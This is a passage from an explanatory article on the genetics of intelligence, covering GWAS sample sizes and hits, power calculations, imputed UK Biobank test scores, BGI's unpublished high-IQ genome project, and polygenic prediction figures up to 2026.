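Even the strongest variant for years of schooling explained only 0.022% of the differences between people, and each copy was associated with about one month of school. IGF2R had once been credited with a share of IQ differences roughly 100 times as large. By the 40/q rule, reliably detecting a variant this weak takes about 180,000 people. The consortium had only a 23% chance of finding this particular variant, and it probably succeeded in finding one because there were many others like it.

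A score that added up all the measured variants explained about 2% of the differences in schooling in a Swedish sample and about 2.5% of the differences in Swedish conscripts' cognitive test scores. The score that Davies and colleagues had built from intelligence tests two years earlier had explained about 1%, so at that point the best genetic predictor of intelligence came from a study of schooling.

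Education studies then grew quickly. The review *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* lists 74 regions of the genome linked to years of schooling in a study of 293,723 people. Adding volunteers brought the sample to 405,072 and yielded 162 independent variants, according to *Evaluating the Causal Association Between Educational Attainment and Asthma*. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues found 1,271 variants in 1.1 million people, with help from the consumer genetics company 23andMe. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues found 3,952 in about 3 million people.

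But many of these are not variants for intelligence. *Genetic Association of Phosphodiesterases With Human Cognitive Performance* lists other things that help people stay in school, including motivation, orderliness, perseverance, educated parents and good schools. Deary and colleagues put the genetic correlation between education and intelligence at 0.70–0.80. This measures how far the same variants affect both traits in the same direction, with 1 meaning complete agreement. They also describe a study in which a genetic score for education explained twice as much of the variation among people raised by their biological parents as among adoptees, so the score partly reflected the home that parents with those variants provide.

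Using education as a proxy for intelligence can even give the wrong direction for a genetic association. Variants linked to more education tend to go with a higher risk of schizophrenia, although those linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk. Researchers have tried to isolate the "non-cognitive" part of education by subtracting the genetic results for a cognitive test from those for schooling. The remainder still has a genetic correlation of 0.31 with other measures of intelligence, probably because the test was short and missed some of people's ability. *A combined analysis*, discussed below, used education more carefully, as an aid to studying intelligence instead of a replacement for it.

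### The first hits for intelligence

The first genome-wide significant associations with intelligence came two years after the first ones with education. *Genetic contributions to variation in general cognitive function* (Davies, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) pooled data from 53,949 people and found three associated regions. *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* (Trampush, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found two in 35,298 people from the COGENT consortium, which combines studies that gave their participants several cognitive tests.

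Studies then grew larger with UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health data on about half a million British volunteers, many of whom took a two-minute reasoning test. In 2017 Suzanne Sniekers and colleagues reported 18 regions from 78,308 people, 54,119 of them from UK Biobank, according to *Dynamics of cognitive variability with age and its genetic underpinning*.

Three much larger studies followed in 2018, all relying heavily on the same volunteers. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* used education data to make the estimates for intelligence more precise. Davies, Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*, used cognitive tests alone. Savage, Jansen, Stringer and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links*, also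 used only cognitive tests and found 205 regions, 190 of them new.

For the next eight years, no one published a larger GWAS of intelligence. In October 2026, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues raised the sample to 490,700 people in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* by estimating the scores of volunteers who had never taken the test.

| Year | Study | Trait | People | Genome-wide significant hits |
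|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Butcher and colleagues | Intelligence | 860 in mixtures, then 2,782 | 0 |
| 2011 | Davies and colleagues | Intelligence | 3,511 | 0 |
| 2013 | Lencz and colleagues | Intelligence | 5,000 | 0 |
| 2013 | International consortium | Education | 101,069 | 3 loci |
| 2014 | Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Intelligence | 7,100 | 0 |
| 2014 | Benyamin and colleagues | Intelligence | 17,989 | 0 |
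| 2015 | Davies and colleagues | Intelligence | 53,949 | 3 loci |
| 2016 | Okbay and colleagues | Education | 293,723 | 74 loci |
| 2016 | The same study, enlarged | Education | 405,072 | 162 independent variants |
| 2017 | Trampush and colleagues | Intelligence | 35,298 | 2 loci |
| 2017 | Sniekers and colleagues | Intelligence | 78,308 | 18 loci |
| 2018 | *A combined analysis* | Intelligence, aided by education data | 248,428 | 187 loci |
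| 2018 | Davies and colleagues | Intelligence | 300,486 | 148 loci (178 lead variants) |
| 2018 | Savage and colleagues | Intelligence | 269,867 | 205 loci |
| 2018 | Lee and colleagues | Education | 1.1 million | 1,271 independent variants |
| 2022 | Okbay and colleagues | Education | 3 million | 3,952 independent variants |
| 2026 | van den Berg and colleagues | Intelligence, partly estimated | 490,700 | 620 lead variants |

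The last column mixes different units. Because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, one real effect can push hundreds of them past the threshold. Researchers group these variants into regions of the genome called loci. One locus can contain several lead variants, which are the strongest ones that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. The results of the 2018 study by Davies and colleagues can be accurately reported as 11,600 significant variants, 434 "independent" variants under a loose definition, 178 lead variants under a stricter one, or 148 loci.

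The 205 loci from 2018 and the 620 lead variants from 2026 are counts of different things, so they don't show that discoveries tripled. The closest comparison is between 178 and 620 lead variants, but the tests and statistical methods behind those two counts also differ.

The 2018 studies share too many participants to be added together or treated as independent confirmations. Davies and colleagues checked the 18 loci from 2017 in their own sample, which was nearly four times as large and included some of the same people. Eleven were genome-wide significant. The other seven could still be real associations whose effects the smaller study overestimated by chance.

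### Why there was nothing for so long, and then hundreds

A simple model reproduces most of this history. It assumes that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, that their effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that together they explain 20% of the differences between people, so the average variant explains 0.002%. In a study of n people, the test statistics of these variants have a variance of 1 + 0.00002n, where the 1 comes from chance and the rest from real effects. A variant counts as a hit if its statistic is above 5.45 or below −5.45.

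| People | Hits expected in the model | Loci found |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 18,000 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 54,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 78,000 | 7 | 18 |
| 270,000 | 310 | 205 |

With 3,500 people, the variance is 1.07, almost exactly what pure chance would produce. At 54,000 people, real effects contribute about as much to the variance as chance does, but only the very largest effects pass the threshold. At 270,000, real effects contribute more than five times as much as chance, and about 3% of the variants pass. Between the first and last rows, the sample grows 77-fold and the expected number of hits grows more than 200,000-fold.

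After that, growth is steadier. In the model, each extra 100,000 people between 300,000 and one million adds about 280 hits on average, because more variants always lie just below the current limit of detection. Studies of education followed a similar course between 2018 and 2022, when the sample grew 2.7-fold and the number of hits 3.1-fold. Growth must eventually slow as the undiscovered effects get smaller, but in the model even a study of three million people would find only about half of the variants.

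The steady phase of discovery depends on variants having effects of different sizes. If 1,000 variants each explained 0.02% of the variance, the 2015 study would have found about 15 of them and the 2018 studies nearly all, leaving few for larger studies to find.

The model is crude: it treats variants as independent and perfectly measured, and the figure of 10,000 is a round number chosen because it fits reasonably well. But it does show that the empty results up to 2014 were almost inevitable. Doubling a sample from 5,000 to 10,000 people would have produced no visible increase in discoveries.

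### Filling in missing test scores

The long pause after 2018 was due more to a shortage of cognitive test scores than to a shortage of DNA data. UK Biobank supplied 73% of the people in the study by Savage and colleagues, and no comparable new collection with cognitive tests followed to keep samples growing.

Van den Berg and colleagues enlarged their UK Biobank sample by gathering every score on its reasoning test and averaging each person's scores. The test has 13 or 14 questions, and volunteers had taken it up to five times, in person or online. Using every score gave them 283,418 people, compared with 146,467 who had usable scores from the first visit.

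Then they estimated, or imputed, scores for the 38% of volunteers of European ancestry who had never taken the test. They used a program to find broad patterns in the volunteers' other data and predict the missing scores from them. The first attempt used 154 variables that correlated with the test, but the results carried too much of the non-cognitive signal found in education. The researchers therefore kept only the 82 variables with a stronger genetic link to measured intelligence than to that signal.

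To check the estimates, the researchers hid the real scores of a random group of volunteers and used the program to predict them. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.46. Dropping the 72 variables had lowered the correlation from 0.52 in the first attempt. For comparison, when people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6.

| Data | People | Lead variants |
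|---|---|---|
| Test at first visit | 146,467 | 92 |
| Average of all tests taken | 283,418 | 390 |
| Measured and imputed scores | 455,402 | 550 |
| The same, plus COGENT | 490,700 | 620 |

The jump from 92 to 390 came partly from better measurement. Van den Berg and colleagues found 315 lead variants when they used only each person's earliest score, and 75 more when they averaged repeated tests in the same 283,418 people.

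People with real test scores seem to have added about twice as many lead variants per person as people with imputed scores. About 172,000 people with imputed scores added 160 lead variants, or 93 per 100,000 people. The 35,298 people from COGENT, who had taken real tests, added 70, or nearly 200 per 100,000. The comparison is rough, because each added person yields more discoveries in a larger study and COGENT's tests were more thorough.

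The total sample of 490,700 overstates the growth since 2018, because only about 319,000 of those people had taken a cognitive test. That is 6% more than in the study by Davies and colleagues eight years earlier.

Imputation was also meant to make the sample more representative. Volunteers who took the test were better educated and less deprived than those who didn't, and such selection can distort genetic results. One sign of distortion is a negative correlation between a variant's direct effect and the apparent effect of parental DNA that the child did not inherit. That correlation was −0.54 using first-visit scores and −0.28 using the average of all tests. With imputed scores added, it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

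It is unclear how much of the new signal reflects intelligence. The imputed scores had a genetic correlation of 0.74 with the measured ones, so other influences may have contributed, although the correlation could also be lower because the people who took the test differed from those who didn't. The combined data had slightly higher genetic correlations with education and household income than the measured scores did. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the data probably include some non-cognitive signal, such as socioeconomic status.

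However, the combined results closely resembled COGENT's, which came from different people and different tests. Polygenic scores built from the larger data also predicted measured ability better in three separate groups. This improvement would be surprising if the extra genetic associations mostly reflected income or schooling, and it also appeared in analyses that controlled for the parents' DNA.

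The method still assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to people's DNA, and that imputed scores have the same relationship to each variant as real scores would have had. Neither assumption can be fully verified. Van den Berg and colleagues warn against treating imputed scores as interchangeable with real test scores, and say it is best to measure cognitive ability well in the first place. They analysed only people of European ancestry, so the results may not apply to people of other ancestries.

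### Rare variants with larger effects

The arrays used in most of these studies measure common variants. Van den Berg and colleagues also searched the protein-coding DNA of 438,285 people for rare damaging variants, each found in fewer than 1 in 100,000 copies of the genome. These variants are too rare to test one at a time, so the researchers grouped them by gene and compared the scores of people with and without a damaging variant in each gene.

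They found 26 genes in which damage was associated with lower scores. Five had been found using measured scores alone, and the other 21 appeared only when imputed scores were included. The threshold was a false discovery rate below 1%, so on average less than one of the 26 should be a fluke. Fourteen are known causes of developmental disorders, about four times as many as expected in a random set of genes, and eight had no strong earlier link to intelligence or to such disorders.

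The strongest statistical evidence was for IGF1R, a different gene from the IGF2R of the 1998 study. The evidence concerns rare variants that cut the protein short, rather than a common form of the gene. The 154 carriers of such variants in ANKRD12 scored half a standard deviation lower on average, or about 7 IQ points. For SLC8A1, the difference was equivalent to 16 points, but only 19 people carried such a variant, so the true figure could be quite different.

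These effects are far larger than those of common variants, but they explain very little of the variation in the population because so few people carry them. The ANKRD12 variants account for about 0.009% of the differences in scores, while the best education variant of 2013 explained more than twice that share of the differences in schooling. Even if all 26 genes contributed as much as ANKRD12, the total would be about 0.2%.

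Their value is mainly biological. A variant that truncates a protein identifies the gene directly, unlike most hits from common variants. Education was a poor substitute in this search. A sample of nearly the same size yielded only nine genes, six of them among the 26.

Taken together, damaging variants in the newly found genes were also associated with lower cognitive scores in two groups of British children, of 5,283 and 5,621. But no other collection of DNA and test scores is large enough to check the genes one by one, so confirming them individually will take time. Some of the effect could come from carriers whose developmental conditions weren't in their health records, although excluding people with a recorded diagnosis made little difference.

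## What did BGI's high-IQ sequencing project promise, and what came of it?

A study can detect smaller genetic effects by adding volunteers or by choosing ones who each provide more information. Plomin took the second approach in the 1990s, comparing very bright children with average ones. Starting in 2010, a group at BGI, a Shenzhen company that MIT Technology Review called the world's largest DNA-sequencing organisation, tried the same approach with whole genomes and about 20 times as many high scorers as the IGF2R study.

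### How the project began

The project's director, Zhao Bowen, was still a teenager when it started. In 2007 he was a schoolboy intern cleaning test tubes at an agricultural institute in Beijing, according to the Wall Street Journal's *A Genetic Code for Genius?* (2013). He helped sequence the cucumber genome there, then left school for BGI, which set up a cognitive genomics unit and put him in charge. His first plan, to collect DNA from high achievers at local schools, failed because parents didn't want anyone taking their children's blood.

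In the spring of 2010 Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist then at the University of Oregon, visited BGI. He and Zhao started the intelligence project with several colleagues. They switched from blood to saliva samples and looked for volunteers among Chinese students who had attended training camps for the science Olympiads, and among high scorers in the United States and elsewhere.

Plomin supplied most of the DNA. For his own research he had tracked down about 1,600 adults who had enrolled as children in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project on gifted children. By February 2013 BGI had about 2,200 samples, which the Wall Street Journal reported were mostly from people with IQs of 160 or higher. BGI planned to compare their DNA with that of several thousand people from the general population.

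Hsu recruited volunteers by giving talks at places such as Caltech and Google. His slides from August 2011, *Investigating the genetic basis for intelligence*, list several ways to qualify automatically. One was to score 800 out of 800 in mathematics and at least 760 in the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, with slightly lower cutoffs for tests taken before 1995. Others were to hold a PhD from a top-five American programme in physics, mathematics, electrical engineering or theoretical computer science, or to finish in roughly the top 50 in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

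In the online thread *Get genotyped for free (If your IQ is high enough)*, potential volunteers complained that the GRE mathematics section, one of the qualifying tests, was too easy to identify exceptional people. One estimated that 5 to 6% of test-takers got full marks. Christopher Chang, a member of the BGI team, replied that the team knew about the low ceiling and so also required a very high verbal score. They accepted the Putnam, a mathematics competition, because some extremely intelligent people missed the verbal cutoff, especially if English wasn't their first language. About 500 qualified volunteers had come through the website by early 2013.

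The Shenzhen government agreed to pay half the cost and BGI the other half, but the Wall Street Journal gave no total. Hsu's slides mention BGI's goal of eventually sequencing a genome for less than $1,000. At that price 2,200 genomes would cost about $2 million, but BGI had not reached it when the project began, so the actual cost was probably higher.

### The forecasts and the alarm

Zhao told the Wall Street Journal in February 2013 that he hoped to publish first findings that summer. "Our data will be ready in three months' time," he said. Within a week this had become a much bigger promise in the title of a critical post, *"Genius Genes" to be Named in Three Months, Says Chinese "Wunderkind"* (Shanks, 2013). Shanks pointed out that Plomin had announced such findings before and that little had come of them. He expected another round of ill-informed headlines and perhaps new enthusiasm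 for eugenics.

Zhao told MIT Technology Review that he expected to pinpoint small variations in thousands of genes, and that 40 to 80% of intelligence was inherited. These beliefs gave him reason to doubt that his sample of 2,200 people was large enough. If 2,000 genes contribute equally to a heritability of 50%, each explains 0.025% of the differences in IQ, and by the 40/q rule a study needs 160,000 randomly chosen people to detect one of them. His sample would have to be far more informative than a random sample of the same size to make up the difference.

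Hsu told *Nature News* (2013) in May that an exceptional person gives "an order of magnitude more statistical power" than a random one, and added, "I'd say we have a fighting chance". Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had no objection in principle to research on intelligence, but said the team was "almost certainly wrong" if it thought it was likely to get much useful data.

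Hsu's reply on his blog showed that the two men disagreed less than the article suggested. He expected at most a few genome-wide significant hits and wrote, "We may get zero!" When a reader asked why he was running the project at all, Hsu answered that nobody yet knew how many variants there were or how large their effects might be, and that many studies of height had failed before samples of around 10,000 people produced the first hits. This was a reasonable defence of an experiment, but newspapers had described the project as something closer to a breakthrough.

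In March 2013, Edge's *"Chinese Eugenics" Goes Viral* listed the publications that had picked up an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller about China's plans. One was VICE, whose *China Is Engineering Genius Babies* described a "state-endorsed genetic engineering project". VICE reported that BGI was close to finding the variants behind intelligence, and that parents could then choose their brightest embryo and raise each generation's IQ by 5 to 15 points. WBUR (2013), a Boston radio station, paired this with a Slate rebuttal denying that China was engineering babies.

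Hsu called the VICE story "nuts". The project edited no genes and handled no embryos, and the Shenzhen government was paying for basic research. But Shanks noted that Hsu had openly discussed selecting embryos for intelligence variants and even "possible near term genetic engineering for intelligence". Hsu described such applications as secondary and said he mainly wanted to know how a genome of only a few gigabits could produce a human brain.

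### How much is a very high IQ worth?

Most people in a random sample score fairly close to the average, so their DNA provides little evidence about any one variant. The evidence each person contributes is roughly proportional to the square of their distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. These squares average 1 across a random sample. Someone with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean and so provides about as much evidence as nine random people, and someone with an IQ of 160 provides about as much as 16. Hsu's "order of magnitude" was therefore correct, since 2,000 people at three to four standard deviations provide as much evidence as about 18,000 to 32,000 random people, provided the study compares them with a very large control group.

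The sample was also too small. If a variant explains 0.02% of the differences in IQ and its two letters are equally common in the population, the favourable letter makes up about 52% of copies among people four standard deviations above the mean, instead of 50%. With 2,000 people, and therefore 4,000 copies, the standard error of that percentage is 0.8 points. The expected difference is about 2.5 standard errors, but genome-wide significance requires 5.45, so the study would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of detecting the variant.

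For an 80% chance of detection, a study needs about 200,000 randomly chosen people, or about 11,000 people with IQs above 160. On a bell curve only 1 person in 32,000 scores that high, so BGI would have had to recruit every such person in a population of 350 million. With a cutoff of 145, it would have needed about 19,000 people, but a population of 14 million has that many. A higher cutoff reduces laboratory costs but makes recruitment much harder.

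The control group matters too. Yang, Wray and Visscher (2009), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, derived a formula for comparing studies of a disease with studies of a measured trait such as height. They treated the disease as the extreme end of an underlying scale, so the same formula works for very high IQ. If i is the average distance of the cases above the mean in standard deviations, the equivalent number of random people is approximately

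i² × (cases × controls) / (cases + controls).

With twice as many controls as cases, the study provides two-thirds of the statistical information it would with unlimited controls. The table applies this ratio to 2,000 cases at different levels of selection. Most people above a cutoff are only just above it, so the averages rise slowly.

| Who the cases are | Average distance above the mean | Worth with unlimited controls | Worth with 4,000 controls |
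|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 740 (IQ above 145) | 3.3 SD | 21,600 | 14,400 |
| Top 1 in 3,300 | 3.7 SD | 27,200 | 18,100 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 SD | 31,300 | 20,900 |
| Top 1 in 32,000 (IQ above 160) | 4.2 SD | 35,700 | 23,800 |

Ordinary studies of about this size show roughly what BGI could have found. The 2014 study of 17,989 children found no significant variants, and the 2017 study of 35,298 people found two regions. Hsu was about right to expect a few hits or none.

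In his 2011 slides, Hsu used a simple model in which about 1,000 genes had equal effects, and concluded that a study would have good power once it had more high scorers than genes. In that model, 2,000 people averaging 3.5 standard deviations above the mean should indeed yield about 300 genome-wide significant hits. But the result depends heavily on the assumed number of genes. With 10,000 genes, the expected number of hits falls to about 0.5. Both figures are on the high side, because the model attributes all differences in IQ to genes.

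Elsewhere in the slides, Hsu gave a more careful calculation for 2,000 cases above 3.5 standard deviations and 4,000 controls. If variants affecting intelligence had frequencies and effects like those known for height, the study should find 3.5 of them. Hsu presented this as a "historic opportunity" to find a significant number of genes linked to IQ. That was optimistic even by his own estimate, and the comparison with height proved too favourable.

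The argument that a high scorer is worth many random people rests on two further assumptions. One is that effects add up, so that the brightest people have more of the same favourable variants that everyone else carries. If exceptional intelligence came from unusual combinations of variants, comparing frequencies one variant at a time could miss the cause. The evidence mostly supports the additive assumption. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes a study of 11,000 twin pairs in which heritability was 50% in the top 15% of scorers and 55% in the rest. In *Thinking positively*, Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015) studied 360,000 sibling pairs and 9,000 twin pairs from Swedish conscription records and also found that high intelligence ran in families about as strongly as ordinary differences did. However, "high" there meant roughly the top 4%, a far less selective group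 than 1 in 10,000.

The other assumption is that tests measure intelligence accurately at the extreme. People with exceptional scores have usually had some luck as well as ability. If the qualifying test correlates with intelligence at 0.8, people who average four standard deviations above the mean on the test average only 3.2 above it on intelligence, and each counts for about 10 random people rather than 16. Ordinary studies use imperfect tests too, which cancels some or all of this loss. But selecting physicists and mathematics champions may also favour mathematical skill, ambition or good schooling over general intelligence, which no formula can correct for.

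Hsu also hoped the project would go beyond a GWAS. In the comments under his reply to *Nature News*, he said that whole genomes should allow other analyses, for example of mutational load, the total burden of slightly harmful mutations a person carries. This total can be informative even when no single mutation is. But a gifted sample is poorly suited to finding harmful mutations in individual genes, because the evidence would be the absence of those mutations. In the 2026 UK Biobank analysis, only about 1 in 2,800 people carried a damaging variant in ANKRD12. A group of 2,200 people of ordinary intelligence would therefore include fewer than one carrier on average, so finding none among 2,200 gifted people would be uninformative.

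### What happened to the genomes

BGI first offered to read selected variants on a chip, then upgraded volunteers to whole genomes. One volunteer in the recruitment thread received an email in February 2013 promising results in May. The website later listed July instead, and in August people were still asking whether anyone had received anything. The team could have released files in June, but those files didn't distinguish positions that matched the standard human genome from positions the sequencer had failed to read, so the team had to process the data again.

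On 18 August, Hsu reported in *Dreams of DNA machines* (2013) that BGI had sequenced everyone who had qualified through the website and returned a sample by about September 2012. If Zhao's "data" meant the volunteers' sequences, which is the easier reading of his forecast, he was at most about three months late for this group. Many later volunteers were still waiting.

The same update described a more serious problem, a dispute with Illumina, the American company whose machines BGI had used for the sequencing. BGI had then bought Complete Genomics, one of Illumina's competitors. According to Hsu, Illumina vigorously opposed the purchase, ostensibly on national security grounds. Relations between the companies deteriorated, and Hsu wrote that the intelligence project had "not escaped collateral impact". He didn't say what the impact was, but BGI put its effort into building its own sequencing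 machines, and the intelligence project seems to have been left without a sponsor inside the company.

Volunteers eventually got their data, though in some cases it was incomplete. Two of them compared files in the thread and found that one was about 500 megabytes and the other 131. One of the two believed that BGI had read each position only about four times on average. Sequencing this shallow makes rare variants harder to find. If exactly four reads cover a position where a person's two copies differ, all four will come from the same copy one time in eight, and the difference won't show up.

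Zhao hoped for findings in the summer of 2013, but more than 13 years later BGI's group appears not to have published any association result from these genomes. MacArthur's prediction has held up, partly because of a commercial dispute he could not have foreseen. The project did not test Hsu's "fighting chance", since the team never reported an analysis.

The project's most useful product was software. In June 2013, Hsu passed on news in *WDIST and PLINK* of a program from the BGI group that did many calculations more than 100 times as fast as PLINK, a standard tool for genetic association studies, and occasionally more than 1,000 times as fast. The group released the code for anyone to use, and the program became PLINK 1.9, with Chang as its main developer. Larger studies made the project's own sample obsolete, but the software probably helped them, because speed mattered more as samples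 grew from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands.

### Other studies of very high IQs

Plomin pursued the same idea separately. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes his plan to study 2,000 people with IQs above 160 and to sequence the protein-coding DNA of 1,000 of them. The first results came from a cheaper method, a chip that reads known variants in protein-coding DNA.

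*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people of extremely high intelligence with 3,253 people from a Minnesota twin study. The high scorers came from Duke University's Talent Identification Program, which gives college admissions tests to gifted 12-year-olds. Press reports named a different programme as the source of Plomin's samples for BGI, so it is unclear how many people took part in both projects.

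Spain and colleagues tested about 70,000 protein-altering variants and found none that reached genome-wide significance. The strongest candidate, in the gene PLXNB2, appeared to explain 0.16% of the differences in intelligence. It had no significant effect in two British groups of 4,072 and 6,461 children, with p-values of 0.56 and 0.94. Spain and colleagues attributed the failure to replicate to limited statistical power. But if the variant really explained 0.16%, its effect had about a 72% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in the smaller group and an 89% chance in the larger, and the chance that both would miss it was only about 3%. The original estimate was probably too high, as one would expect for the best result out of 70,000, and the effect may not exist.

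The study's IQ estimates show how hard it is to measure extreme scores. Spain and colleagues converted the childhood test scores to an average IQ of 176, with 94% of the group above 170. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 650,000 scores above 170, so the whole United States would have about 500 such people of all ages. The study had more than 1,300. The 176 average comes from a conversion scale and can't be taken as an ordinary IQ. The same paper describes the group as the top 0.03% of the population, which on a bell curve means IQs above about 151.

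This changes how much the study could have found. Spain and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.15% of the differences. Two years later, Zabaneh, Krapohl and colleagues (2017), in *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, described nearly the same people as having IQs above 147 and gave a 70% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.25%. The formula from Yang and colleagues reproduces the 80% figure if the average IQ really was 176, and the 70% figure if the cases were simply the top 0.03%. The second assumption is more believable, and it makes the study equivalent to one of about 13,000 random people, too few to expect any hits.

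Together, the protein-altering variants accounted for 17.4% of the differences in intelligence, although some of this could come from neighbouring variants that the chip did not read. Spain and colleagues also found that the ratio of rare variants linked to high intelligence to those linked to lower intelligence was smaller than expected by chance. They took this as a sign that rare variants are more often harmful than helpful, but cautioned that ancestry differences between the two groups could also explain it. The 2026 search for rare damaging variants, which used a far larger sample, supports their interpretation.

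In their 2017 study, Zabaneh and colleagues tested 5,685 variants in the HLA region, a stretch of chromosome 6 full of immune-system genes that ordinary genotyping chips cover poorly. The strongest association with intelligence passed the significance threshold for the region but not the genome-wide one, and it did not replicate. Together, the variants explained about 0.3% of the differences in intelligence, and a score built from them did not predict intelligence in 6,710 British adolescents.

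*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) produced the best results for the high-IQ approach. It compared 1,238 people from the top 0.03% of intelligence with 8,172 controls. Three variants near the gene ADAM12 reached genome-wide significance but did not replicate in published studies of ordinary intelligence or education. However, the results as a whole had a genetic correlation of 0.86 with intelligence in the general population, which is good evidence that extreme and ordinary intelligence mostly involve the same variants.

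A polygenic score from the 2018 study explained 1.6% of the differences in intelligence among 3,414 people who had not been selected for high scores. A score from the 2015 study of about 54,000 ordinary people had explained about 1%. The high scorers were therefore at least as informative as Hsu had argued, although the larger study had the disadvantage of combining groups who took different tests. If BGI had analysed its genomes, it might have produced a score of roughly this strength. Parents who used such a score to choose the best of ten embryos could have expected a gain of about 2 IQ points, compared with the 5 to 15 that VICE had reported. The gain would have been smaller if part of the score's link with intelligence came from family background.

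## How much can DNA predict about intelligence in 2026?

The best genetic score in 2013, built from data on years of schooling, explained about 2.5% of the differences in intelligence, more than the later high-IQ study did. In 2018, Savage and colleagues reported a score that explained up to 5.2% in people outside their study, and James Lee's team, using data on the schooling of 1.1 million people, reached 7–10% in two American cohorts.

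After that, the published figures seem to fall. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev collected several of them in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a critique he wrote when the company Nucleus Genomics launched an IQ predictor for adults. A 2022 genetic score from Florian Privé's team explained 2.6% of the differences on UK Biobank's short reasoning test, and a 2023 score from Chia-Yen Chen's team explained 2.88%. The score from the 2022 education study of three million people explained about 6% of the differences in cognitive performance.

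The results differ because the teams used different tests, volunteers and training data, each of which can change the result a lot, not because prediction got worse. *Intelligence Polygenic Score Is More Predictive of Crystallized Measures* (Loughnan et al., 2023) found that a score for intelligence predicted American children's learned knowledge better than their performance on tests that depend less on learning. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of thousands of British children in which the link between education-related variants and test scores strengthened between ages 4 and 16. A figure for variance explained therefore means little without details of the test and the sample.

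| Year | Score | Test and people | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | International education study | Army tests, Swedish conscripts | About 2.5% |
| 2018 | Savage and colleagues | Various intelligence tests, independent samples | Up to 5.2% |
| 2018 | Lee and colleagues | Cognitive tests, two American cohorts | 7–10% |
| 2022 | Privé and colleagues | UK Biobank reasoning test, British volunteers | 2.6% |
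| 2022 | Okbay and colleagues (education) | Tests of cognitive performance | About 6% |
| 2023 | Chen and colleagues | UK Biobank reasoning test | 2.88% |
| 2025 | Lin and Plomin | Cognitive ability in early adulthood | 12% |
| 2026 | Herasight | UK Biobank reasoning test, siblings | 16.4% |

### Herasight's score

Herasight, a company that sells genetic screening of embryos, published the last figure in April 2026 in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a paper in the journal *Intelligence and Cognitive Abilities*.

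The company got more information from data that other groups already had. Its researchers tried many ways of scoring each of UK Biobank's 11 cognitive tests and kept the one with the strongest genetic signal. They used a neural network to fill in missing scores, then added published results for related traits. They left out years of education because genetic scores for education lose more of their accuracy when siblings are compared. The main target was the reasoning test, which 182,276 of the volunteers in their training data had taken.

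The researchers kept every sibling in UK Biobank out of the training data and used 4,642 pairs to check the result. In the first check, which ignored family ties, people whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on the test, on average. Squaring that correlation gives the 16.4%.

Then they gave each family its own baseline, so that only differences between siblings counted. This isolates the direct effect, which was 0.355. A gap of one standard deviation in the polygenic score goes with a difference of about 6.1 IQ points between strangers and 5.3 between siblings. The effect between siblings was therefore about 88% as large, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. The drop looks bigger when measured as variance explained, because that is the square of the effect, and 0.355 squared is only 12.6%.

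The second check used 736 pairs of siblings aged 9 and 10 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States, who had taken ten tests. The score's effect was 0.380 when family ties were ignored and 0.363 between siblings. With so few pairs, the true loss within families could be anywhere from zero to about 30%. The ABCD result matters mainly because the score explained about 14% of the differences in these children's test performance, even though their data weren't used to build it.

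Volunteering may distort the UK Biobank result. Able and educated people are more likely to join, so if a sibling with a low polygenic score joined, something else had probably raised their ability. That shrinks the gap between siblings' test scores, which is why Herasight's researchers argue that their estimate is conservative. But volunteers probably also grew up in a narrower range of homes than the general public, so family background would explain less of the variation in their scores. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

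The score works less well in people of other ancestries. Among 1,491 African American children in ABCD, its correlation with test results was 66% as strong as among children of European ancestry, so it explained less than half as much of the variance, or around 6%. The correlation was 89% as strong among 1,985 Hispanic children and 59% as strong among East Asian children, though there were only 136 East Asian children in the sample. Such a drop is expected because variants that are usually inherited together in one population may not be in another.

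### What outsiders can check

Herasight has not disclosed the algorithm behind its score. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the full algorithm, and the handling editor encouraged the company to provide it. The company refused because the score is part of a product it sells. Two reviewers accepted the refusal, but the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper.

The journal published it anyway, but acknowledged in an editor's note that the prediction figures "cannot be independently verified" without the algorithm. All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it. An associate editor also consults for the company but, according to the note, had no part in the decision.

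Herasight's researchers also built a benchmark score with a standard public method, to show that their conclusions didn't depend on their undisclosed one. They approximated Savage and colleagues' 2018 study with the UK Biobank siblings removed, and repeated their own analyses. The results support the finding that most of a cognitive score's predictive power remains when siblings are compared. They can't confirm the 16.4%, which depends on the undisclosed parts of the method. An outside group with its own DNA data and test scores could check that figure without seeing the algorithm, by having Herasight score the DNA and comparing the predictions with the test results. Until someone does this, 16.4% is a plausible figure from an interested party. The ABCD result makes it more believable, but Herasight ran that analysis too.

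### Correcting for a short test

People who repeat the two-minute UK Biobank test often get quite different results. Part of any result comes from lucky guesses, tiredness or a distracting noise, and nobody can predict those from DNA. A polygenic score therefore predicts results on this test less accurately than it would on a two-hour one.

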